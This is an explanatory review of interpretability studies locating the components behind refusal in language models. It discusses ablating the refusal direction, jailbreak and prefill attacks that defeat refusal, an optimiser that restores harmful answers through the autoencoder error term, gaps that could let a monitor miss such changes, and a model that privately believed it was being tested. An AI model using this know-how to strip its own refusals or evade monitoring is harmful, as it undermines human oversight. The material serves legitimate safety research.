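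Eswar and colleagues describe refusal as concentrated in the MLP blocks because 78 percent of one method's top rows in Llama-3.1-8B come from the two matrices that feed the MLP neurons. But those matrices contain 28,672 of the 43,008 rows in each layer, so about 67 percent of a random list would also come from them. Attention rows made up about 15 percent of the method's list, compared with 24 percent of all rows. The MLP blocks are somewhat overrepresented, but less than the 78 percent figure alone suggests.

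Their results are also evidence against judging a ranking by its stability. Ranking rows by average activation gave nearly the same order with 8 text samples as with 128 (rank correlation 0.994). Yet zeroing the top rows from an activation-based ranking reduced refusals of hate requests from 49 to 12 percent, the opposite of the intended effect. An auditor who reran the ranking on new prompts and got the same ten heads would still not know whether they were the right ones.

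The lists also differed by type of harm. In Qwen3-8B, the Jaccard index was 0.45 between the lists for hate and crime, and 0.29 between those for medical and legal requests. Between a list from the first pair and one from the second, it was at most 0.13. A list compiled from requests about crime may therefore leave out most of the rows that matter for whether a model refuses medical requests.

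## Component sets that reproduce refusal, and what the rest can still do

A ranking of heads or neuron rows doesn't show how strongly refusal depends on everything below the cut-off. A more direct approach is to find a set of components that accounts for nearly all of refusal, then test the components outside it.

### Four sets of blocks

Siu and colleagues searched for such sets in Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Mistral Small 3.2 (24B). They edited whole attention and MLP blocks, but only those before the layer where they read the refusal direction, which is roughly the first half of each model. To edit a block, they removed the part of its output along the refusal direction. When they edited all of these blocks, a classifier rated 83 to 96 percent of the replies to 512 harmful requests as harmful.

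They then looked for a smaller set with nearly the same effect. Gemma has 27 candidates, counting the embedding, and therefore about 134 million possible sets. Since nobody can test them all, Siu and colleagues used backward elimination:

1. Start with every candidate in the set.
2. Drop the block that matters least to the projection, and repeat until the set keeps only about 95 percent of its effect on the projection.
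3. Keep dropping blocks, now judging by the model's replies, until any further removal would lower the rate of harmful replies by more than 5 percentage points.

The researchers did not start with an empty set and add blocks to it, because a block that matters only in combination with others looks useless while the model still refuses everything.

| Model | Blocks in the set | Share of the full effect | Effect of editing only the other blocks |
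|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 27 | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The "full effect" is the effect of removing the direction from the residual stream at a single point, so a set of blocks can exceed 100 percent. The last column shows the complement test, which Siu and colleagues call strong validation. The numbers for Gemma and Phi-4-mini are indeed close to zero.

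### What the complement test measures

Siu and colleagues call their sets sufficient, meaning that editing them is enough to reproduce the intervention. For refusal itself, this is a result about necessity, because refusal mostly disappears when the set stops writing along the direction, so N is roughly 88 to 101 percent.

The complement test gives an estimate of F, because editing only the other blocks leaves the set as the only tested part of the model that still writes along the direction. If the unedited models give almost no harmful replies, F is about 98 percent in Gemma, 97 in Phi-4-mini, 82 in Mistral and 65 in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B would then miss the usual 85 percent threshold, and Mistral would narrowly miss it.

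Siu and colleagues suggest that these two models encode refusal more redundantly. The Qwen3-4B results are evidence against this, because the separate effects add up to about 125 percent of the full effect, so some refusals need both groups. Mistral's total is also above 100 percent, but a modest rate of harmful replies in the unedited model could explain the excess. The best evidence of redundancy is in Gemma, where the separate effects add up to only 90 percent.

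A complement test result near zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the other blocks supply a large part of the refusal direction. If a model refuses whenever its projection onto that direction is above 5, and the set supplies 5.5 of a total of 10, editing out the set's contribution leaves 4.5 and ends refusal. Editing out the other blocks' contribution leaves 5.5, so the model still refuses, and the test shows no effect from blocks that supply 45 percent of the signal.

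### Whether refusal is "not diffusely encoded"

Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal is "not diffusely encoded across a transformer". The selected blocks, 28 to 48 percent of the total, supply 50 to 63 percent of the direction. They would supply 28 to 48 percent if every block contributed equally, so the signal is only moderately concentrated.

The sets seem fairly specific to refusal. In Phi-4-mini, editing all the blocks lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 22 points and the score on a school mathematics test by 28. Editing only the set lowered them by 2 and 1.4 points. Some of this difference may arise because the experimenters edited the set along only about half of the stream's dimensions in this comparison.

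Identifying exactly which blocks belong is harder. At least two blocks were practically tied for removal at 55 to 73 percent of the steps in the last stage, so Siu and colleagues repeated the search, choosing randomly among the tied blocks. Between 8 and 12 blocks per model appeared in all four runs. In Phi-4-mini, 8 blocks appeared every time and another 9 only sometimes. The sets worked about equally well, but an auditor who received only one of them would not know that.

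The stopping thresholds also affect the rate of harmful replies. Siu and colleagues report that with the loosest threshold in the projection stage, the rate fell from 92 to 74 percent in Phi-4-mini and from 89 to 69 percent in Qwen3-4B, yet they describe it as stable to within about five points across thresholds.

Backward elimination can also stop too early. It ends when removing any single block would do too much damage, but removing several at once might still be harmless, as Hadad and colleagues point out for circuits in general. This could happen if two blocks have opposite effects. Siu and colleagues don't claim that their sets are the smallest possible, and they report no comparison with random sets of the same size. The complement is only a partial substitute for that comparison because it excludes every selected block, while a random set would usually contain some of them.

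Two of the selected MLP blocks in Qwen3-4B write against the refusal direction. Dropping one of them from the edited set lowered the rate of harmful replies by about 10 points, although we might expect editing it to strengthen refusal. This may be because its output also changes what later blocks do.

The search did not cover the second half of each model. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measured how strongly blocks write towards refusal wording in 12 model configurations. In 11 of them, the MLP blocks wrote more than the attention blocks, and the largest MLP contribution came from the final layer, which Siu and colleagues could not have selected. That layer may only convert an earlier decision to refuse into refusal wording, but a full account of refusal would have to include it.

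Their sets also concern a single direction, computed from harmful requests. Joad and colleagues found that removing a direction built from 11 kinds of refusal weakened all of them. Part of the mechanism is therefore probably shared, but this doesn't show that the same blocks produce every kind of refusal.

On balance, these results rule out an even spread across blocks, but they don't support a short list of components, because a third of the blocks still contains many heads and thousands of neurons.

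### Searching again after the removal

A complement can look inactive because the experimenter tested it only as a whole. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, found a circuit with F of at least 85 percent, deleted it from the graph, and ran the same search on what was left. In all four models, the new circuits had an F near zero. Deleting only the 20 most necessary edges gave the same result.

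This is better evidence than a single complement score, because the search could have found a compact backup. According to the study, a search with a different objective, different prompts or a much larger set of edges might still find one. Redundancy in refusal seems most likely to consist of hundreds of small contributions, which is the kind a search for compact circuits would be least likely to find.

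Shi and colleagues proposed a statistical version of the complement test. If a circuit contains everything relevant, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's performance across prompts. Of the circuits they tested in trained models, only the one for continuing repeated sequences passed. A complement whose average score is close to zero could still fail this test if it does slightly better on the prompts where the full model does well.

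### Leaving one layer alone

In a small 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the experimenter removed a refusal direction at every layer, using either one shared direction or a separate one for each layer. A third version exempted the layer with the strongest individual effect. The attack success rates on 100 harmful requests were 97, 97 and 98 percent, respectively, so exempting that layer did not reduce the success rate. The experimenter concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

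That conclusion goes further than the experiment, which shows that the exempt layer can't sustain refusal alone, not that refusal can do without it. The exempt layer was the only one that could still write its own refusal signal, and refusal disappeared anyway. The edits to later layers would also have removed much of what the exempt layer wrote. Showing that refusal survives the loss of a layer would require disabling that layer and leaving the others working. The experimenter did edit layers one at a time to find the strongest, and some of those edits turned refusals into compliance.

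The experiment also covered only one model and exempted only one layer. It counted refusals by keyword, which misclassified some replies. One reply that complied with a request about hazardous waste counted as a refusal because it contained the word "cannot". With these errors corrected, the attack success rate would be about 100 percent, too high to detect a small contribution from the exempt layer.

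Siu and colleagues saw the same pattern with blocks. When they edited almost everything, exempting any one block had almost no effect on the rate of harmful replies. They interpreted this as redundancy, but that interpretation has the same limitation.

### Rebuilding the refusal signal from edges

Circuits of edges are much more selective than sets of blocks. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and divided the computation at a middle layer, where they measured the projection onto the refusal direction. A reconstruction circuit consists of edges before that layer that rebuild the projection, and a transmission circuit consists of edges after it that carry a change in the projection to the output.

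For reconstruction, the clean run was an ordinary harmful request, and the corrupted run had the refusal direction removed throughout the model. A set of 699 of the 260,956 edges (0.27 percent) gave F = 98.8 percent and N = 93.9 percent. These scores measure the projection, so they don't show how the model would reply.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested replies with a different set, the 3,000 highest-ranked edges:

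| Condition | Refusals on 64 harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction removed throughout | 6.3% |
| Only the 3,000 edges keep their normal values | 95.3% |
| Only the 3,000 edges are ablated | 20.3% |

Measured by replies, F is about 102 percent and N about 84 percent, so the other edges still support some refusals when the selected ones are ablated. The selection still clearly matters, because ablating the 3,000 edges lowered the log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating random sets of the same size left them at 4.6 to 4.7.

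With the 3,000 edges ablated, restoring only the projection at the middle layer brought back 94 percent of the lost log-odds. This is good evidence that the natural value of the projection matters to refusal. But the researchers had chosen these edges for how well they rebuilt the projection, so we should expect most of the damage from ablating them to pass through it.

### Two stages or one

The 699 edges stop halfway through the model. To make a circuit that runs from input to output, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu joined them to 10,000 later edges. They compared the result with circuits from a single search over the whole model. The table also includes their circuits for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

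| Circuit | Edges | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: rebuilds the projection | 699 | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Refusal: input to output, two stages | 10,699 | 85.6% | 99.7% |
| Refusal: input to output, one search | 21,605 | 86.5% | 99.1% |
| Refusal: transmits steering | 8,000 | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy: rebuilds the prompt direction | 16,451 | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Sycophancy: rebuilds the response direction | 14,656 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
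| Sycophancy: transmits steering | 2,998 | 91.6% | 99.7% |

The one-stage circuit needed about twice as many edges as the two-stage circuit to reach a similar F. When both had 10,699 edges, the one-stage circuit reached an F of only 71 percent. The difference was larger in the replies. The model refused 91 percent of harmful requests when only the two-stage circuit worked normally, and 52 percent when only the equally large one-stage circuit did.

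The 0.27 percent figure leaves out the thousands of later edges that turn the signal into a refusal, so it does not measure the size of the whole mechanism.

The corrupted run also made the task easier. Removing one direction leaves the rest of the activations from the harmful request in place, including any other information the model has computed about it, so the 699 edges only have to restore what the experimenters removed. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore say that the circuit is not a full account of how the model gets from a harmful request to the refusal signal.

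### The broader circuits behind sycophancy

Sycophancy was harder to explain. It had two directions, one computed from prompts and the other from responses. Rebuilding the prompt direction along complete paths from the input took 16,451 edges, more than 20 times as many as for refusal. For the response direction, the largest circuit tested missed the 85 percent threshold. Sets of 3,000 high-ranking edges scored well for both directions, but many of those edges were just before the point of measurement and didn't connect back to the input.

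Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu then tried a more natural comparison, between a prompt telling the model to be sycophantic and one telling it not to be. Ablating a circuit of 9,776 edges from input to output removed the sycophancy (N = 101 percent), but the circuit alone produced little of it (F = 17 percent). With 99,979 edges, F rose to 77 percent, still below the threshold.

They also swapped parts of the model's state between the two prompts. Swapping only the response direction removed 30 percent of the preference for sycophantic answers, while swapping everything except that direction removed 49 percent. Steering along the response direction had roughly halved the sycophancy score, from 80 to 39. A direction can therefore control a trait effectively even when it carries less than a third of the trait's natural effect.

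They ran no comparable test of refusal with matched harmful and harmless requests, so part of the contrast between the two traits may come from the corrupted runs. They also warn against comparing edge counts across different set-ups. A natural comparison might make the refusal circuit much larger too.

### Transmitting a signal and producing it

Both traits had compact transmission circuits. For refusal, the researchers steered the model towards compliance and looked for the later edges that carried the effect. Steering lowered refusals from 98 to 3 percent. When limited to 8,000 selected edges, it lowered them to 9 percent, and when the researchers blocked those edges, it had no effect.

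Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found similar circuits in three other models. Between 8 and 11 percent of the later edges were enough for 85 percent faithfulness. Steering vectors computed by three methods pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet at least about 90 percent of the edges in one vector's circuit also appeared in another's. The complement scored near zero at every circuit size, including sizes at which the circuit was still too small to be faithful. Cheng and colleagues take the near-zero score as validating completeness, but it is not much evidence of that, because the complements of obviously incomplete circuits score near zero too.

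A circuit that transmits steering may not be the one that produces refusal in normal use. Suppose the projection z ranges from 0 on harmless requests to 10 on harmful ones, and a later component adds max(0, −z) to the score for complying. This component adds nothing on any natural request. But if steering pushes z down to −10, it adds 10, and a search for edges that carry the steering effect will rank it near the top. The same search could miss a component that supports refusal by responding to another sign of harm, because steering along this direction may not affect it.

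*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a similar example in a small network with three hidden units. The third unit carries the signal from input to output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but normally inactive. Patching along a direction that mixes the first two units changes the output exactly as patching the third would. The patch does this by opening a path that the network doesn't use, but an experimenter could easily conclude that the direction carries the signal.

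Large steering vectors make such effects more likely. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares steering with the changes that occur naturally between prompts. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in a Qwen model changing verbs to the past tense, and 26 times as long in a Llama model translating into Spanish. Vectors of natural size did little. Neither task involves refusal, and the researchers chose settings in which steering worked well, so the ratios may not be typical.

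Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu make this distinction and warn that confusing the two kinds of circuit could make monitoring unreliable. A monitor on the transmission circuit would probably catch an attacker who steers the model along the same direction, but it might miss an ordinary jailbreak that prevents the refusal signal from forming in the usual way.

### Models with redundancy built in

All these tests would be easier to judge on a model whose redundancy is already known. Coalson and Hong (2026) come closest to providing one in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, though their aim was to make models harder to jailbreak. They call ordinary refusal "fail-open" because suppressing one direction often ends it. A fail-closed model should keep refusing when part of the mechanism fails.

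Their training runs in up to ten rounds. In each round, they find a direction that the model currently needs for refusal, block it along with those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests without them, so it has to learn a new way to refuse. They also train it to stay close to the original model on harmless requests.

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 28 to 1.6 percent. The best of four other training methods reached 2.1 percent, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Compliance with harmless requests fell from about 95 to 88.5 percent, a smaller drop than with any of the other methods.

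A comparison between two versions of Llama-3-8B is more useful here. In the control version, each round blocked only the newest direction, so the model could still use the older ones.

| Test | All earlier directions blocked | Only the newest blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that clearly induce refusal when added alone | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmful replies after removing all ten directions | 1% | 97% |

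Adding the directions one at a time identifies the same number that can cause refusal in both models. When the directions are removed together, however, refusal persists in one model and breaks down in the other. An auditor who tested only whether each direction can cause refusal would miss this difference. Establishing redundancy therefore requires removing the directions together, in addition to finding several sufficient causes.

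This also makes the first model a possible test case for completeness scores. An explanation that lists only the ten directions should get an N close to zero, because the model refuses almost as often without them. A method that rated this explanation as complete would be wrong.

It is not known what else sustains refusal after the ten directions are removed. Five of the ten are barely active on any prompts. Coalson and Hong think this may mean that later rounds produced nonlinear mechanisms that no single direction can capture. They describe directions rather than components, so it is unclear which heads and MLP blocks produce each direction, or whether several directions depend on the same blocks.

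The routes may not be fully independent either. Coalson and Hong searched the finished Llama model for a new direction. Removing it alone raised the rate of harmful replies to 17 percent, more than removing all ten old directions did. In three other models, the same test gave rates of 0 to 1.5 percent.

Refusal in the same Llama model can survive the loss of ten directions, but this redundancy doesn't protect against every failure. When an attacker could write the first few words of the reply, so that the model seemed to have agreed already, it gave harmful replies 84 to 88 percent of the time.

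## The unexplained remainder in feature-based explanations

Even a complete list of the heads and neurons behind refusal would be hard to interpret, because each one often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Many researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the model's activations in terms of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The rewriting is never exact, and whatever the features miss goes into an error term.

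### Features and the error term

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector h from the residual stream and computes a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Each feature has a fixed vector d, and the autoencoder rebuilds h by adding up the vectors of the active features:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + e

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and e is the error, the difference between h and its reconstruction. Training reduces the size of e but also penalises feature activity, so some error always remains. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features stand in for the block's computation.

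A small error can still carry much of a behaviour. Suppose h = (10, 4, 1), and two features rebuild it as (10, 4, 0). The error is (0, 0, 1), which accounts for 1/117, or 0.9 percent, of the squared length of h. A later component computes a refusal score by adding the first number to 20 times the third:

refusal score = 10 + 20 × 1 = 30

The features supply 10 of the 30 points and the error supplies 20. With only the features working, F is 33 percent. If the researcher also keeps the error and counts it as part of the circuit, F is 100 percent, but two thirds of that score comes from something nobody has interpreted. The error can contribute this much because training makes it small without regard to how later components use it.

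Errors also damage the whole model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model made it only about as good at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate is extrapolated from scaling curves and covers one autoencoder at one layer. A circuit of features needs autoencoders at several layers, so the damage could be greater.

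Papers often reported the damage from inserting an autoencoder in a way that made it look slight. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the autoencoder inserted and 12.0 with the activations set to zero. The autoencoder then "recovers" (12.0 − 2.5)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 95 percent, of the loss. The percentage is high mainly because zeroing the activations is so destructive.

### Two scores for an attribution graph

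Anthropic has tried to measure how much of a computation such errors leave unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

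| Model | Features in the largest transcoder | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When the features replaced all the MLP blocks of the 18-layer model, the modified model still predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

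Ameisen and colleagues explain a single output with an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and the errors. They add each error back at its exact value and freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation. The graph then matches the model's output exactly, but only because the error nodes fill every gap, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. The same was true of the sum that Gao and Gao called an accounting identity. Error nodes send output to other nodes but have no inputs, so a researcher can't trace a path back past them.

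Two scores measure how often this happens. Both use the absolute strength of each connection, scaled so that the inputs to every node add up to 1.

- The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.
- The replacement score is the share of paths, weighted by strength, that lead from the output all the way back to the prompt's tokens instead of stopping at an error node.

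The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 90 percent of its input from features or tokens, the completeness score is 0.9. If every path also has five steps, only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the paths avoid errors, so the replacement score is 0.59.

On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Much of the difference in replacement probably comes from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. As a rough check, 0.80 to the power 2.3 is 0.60, and 0.78 to the power 3.7 is 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores.

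Shorter paths are easier to read but may not match what the model does. In one case, the ordinary transcoders showed a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the model may actually use such chains. A higher replacement score could therefore come partly from skipping steps that the model takes.

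The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers prune them and count what they remove as error. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the completeness score depended on the number of nodes as follows:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes explain more than the next 209 together, much like the long tail of heads.

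This "completeness" differs from the property Wang and colleagues defined because it is computed without damaging the model. Unlike F, it can't exceed 1 or reveal an opposing component, since a connection that works against the output counts as much as one that supports it. However, when Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs against real interventions, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers.

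### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues call their circuits only a partial description of the model's computation. One reason is the error nodes, and another is that the circuits they discuss usually include only some of the features in the graph.

In one example, the researchers gave the model a request for malware with the wording scrambled, and the model refused. Refusal features were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had activated those features. They say the errors may not be surprising, because such text was rare in the transcoder's training data. But many jailbreak attempts also use unusual text, so the errors may be largest on the prompts that matter most to an auditor.

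A graph with no errors could still miss the important step, because freezing the attention patterns leaves out why the model attended to one token rather than another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph linked this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model identified B as the right option.

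The same gap can affect behaviour related to refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results on 129 two-option questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48 percent when a statement of harmful intent accompanied the question. Features for harm interacted with a single refusal feature to turn attention away from the correct option. Weakening the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. An attribution graph would take the altered attention as given, so it could score well on this behaviour without explaining it.

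### Feature sets for refusal in two models

Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, used sparse autoencoders and 861 harmful requests to look for the features behind refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each request, they collected features whose vectors lay close to the refusal direction. They then tested these features in small random groups and discarded groups that hardly affected the probability of a reply beginning with "I". They kept only the features that survived three random repeats of this process.

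They next found that many of the remaining features were inactive on the requests the search had selected them for. They dropped these and trained a small statistical model, called a factorisation machine, to find more. This model scores each feature and every pair of features, so it can detect features that matter in combination.

| Measurement | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct features after pruning | 2,538 | 110 |
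| Harmful replies when the pruned sets are ablated | 33% | 70% |
| Harmful replies when only their active features are ablated | 12% | 43% |
| Distinct features after the search for interactions | 2,702 | 556 |
| Harmful replies when the enlarged sets are ablated | 31% | 57% |

The feature counts are totals over all requests, so the set for any one request may be much smaller. Ablating the same number of random active features produced no harmful replies in Llama and five in Gemma, so the selected features clearly matter to refusal.

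The feature sets are far from complete, especially in Gemma, where ablating them left about two thirds of the requests without a harmful reply. Some of those replies may have been garbled rather than refusals, because the classifier counted only harmful content. The actual refusals could depend on features outside the sets or on the error term, which the researchers left in place, as is usual. The published rates don't distinguish between these possibilities.

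Gemma's set is 23 times as large as Llama's, but this is weak evidence that Gemma's refusal is more spread out. The search allowed up to 20 times as many candidates per layer in Gemma, because larger sets made Llama's output degenerate. The two models also had different autoencoders. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30 percent of their features, so a different autoencoder might produce a different set for the same model.

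The features were not easy to interpret either. Some concerned harm or violence, but automated descriptions linked most of the features to programming and punctuation. The researchers labelled Llama's features by the types of harmful request that activated them. Three people then labelled a sample of these features using their descriptions and top examples, and their majority judgement matched the researchers' labels only 13 percent of the time.

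### Dormant features

The result most relevant to completeness concerns the inactive features, of which there were 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma. Leaving them out of the ablation lowered the rate of harmful replies from 70 to 43 percent in Llama and from 33 to 12 percent in Gemma, even though setting a feature to zero should change nothing if it is already zero. Prakash and colleagues conclude that ablating the active features causes inactive ones to switch on and compensate, which would be a form of self-repair.

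They then ablated only the active features and recorded which dormant ones responded. In Llama, 74 percent became active on chat-format tokens, and about 97 percent of those did so on the marker that opens the text.

These features are unlikely to be backup detectors of harm, because they switch on at the opening marker, before the request. Attention heads read only from the current token and earlier ones, so in an unedited model the state at the marker is the same for every request. A feature that switches on there can respond to the researchers' edit but not to the request. It may still influence the reply, because later tokens can read from the marker.

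In Gemma, the dormant features responded to a wider range of tokens, with only 16 percent of their activity on the opening marker. When the researchers held the dormant features at high values during harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful or refused to discuss it, while Llama produced garbled sentences containing the word "no". The evidence that these features act as a backup for refusal is therefore stronger in Gemma.

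Llama's results also show how two different lists can both pass a removal test. Ablating only the features from the search for interactions, and none in the pruned set, produced harmful replies in 330 of 372 cases. But this also switched off an average of 12 percent of the active features in the pruned set and reduced the activity of the others by 81 percent. The two lists therefore seem to describe connected parts of one mechanism. In Gemma, ablating the added features alone produced only eight harmful replies.

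An ordinary attribution graph would omit every dormant feature, because it includes only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest searching for features that are one ablation away from becoming active. This search would face the same difficulty as conditional co-ablation, since some features may become active only after several others have been ablated.

### Behaviour that returns through the error term

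A developer can also hold refusal features on, so that the model refuses requests it would otherwise answer. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, tested whether the model could still be made to answer. They kept the features held on and used full access to the model's internals to search for a small change elsewhere in the residual stream that would undo the refusal.

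The original behaviour returned in 95.8 percent of the requests on which holding the features had changed the model's behaviour, while the held features moved only a little (a relative drift of 0.131). According to an analysis of the restored activations, the effect came mainly from the error term rather than from other features. A monitor that reads only the autoencoder's features could therefore miss most of the change.

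The result was similar on tasks other than refusal. After an intervention that suppressed knowledge of biology, the search restored 90 of 91 correct answers without any measured movement in the held features. On the Mary and John task, it restored the right name in all 37 cases.

An optimiser found a way to change the reply while the ten chosen features were held fixed. This is strong evidence that those features are not the only way to control the behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because it took an optimiser to find the alternative. Holding ten features fixed constrains only about ten of the thousands of directions in the stream, so it would be surprising if no other direction could change the reply. A small change may also be too weak to activate new features. It would then end up in the error term whether or not the model normally uses that part of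 the stream.

If holding a feature on makes a model refuse, an auditor can conclude that the feature can cause refusal, but not that the model will refuse whenever the feature is active.

### Back to neurons

Some researchers now argue for returning to neurons, which need no error term because their contributions add up exactly to the output of the MLP block. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a Qwen model, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

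Describing the neurons in words leaves another remainder. Tigges and colleagues used written descriptions to simulate how strongly neurons fire, and the simulations repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating those neurons. This result is good, but it applies only to the range where neurons fire strongly. An explanation based on neurons also leaves out the attention heads, so even an exact account of the MLP blocks would be an incomplete account of refusal.

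### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses on work it expects to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned reasoning that models don't put into words and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

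Lindsey gives several reasons for the change, including incidents that need investigation now and newer models that solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had already similarly moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes that move as a turn towards solving practical safety problems directly.

Anthropic has also developed a method that translates activations into text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The rebuilt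 activation is only approximate, so a fluent description can omit something that affects the model's behaviour.
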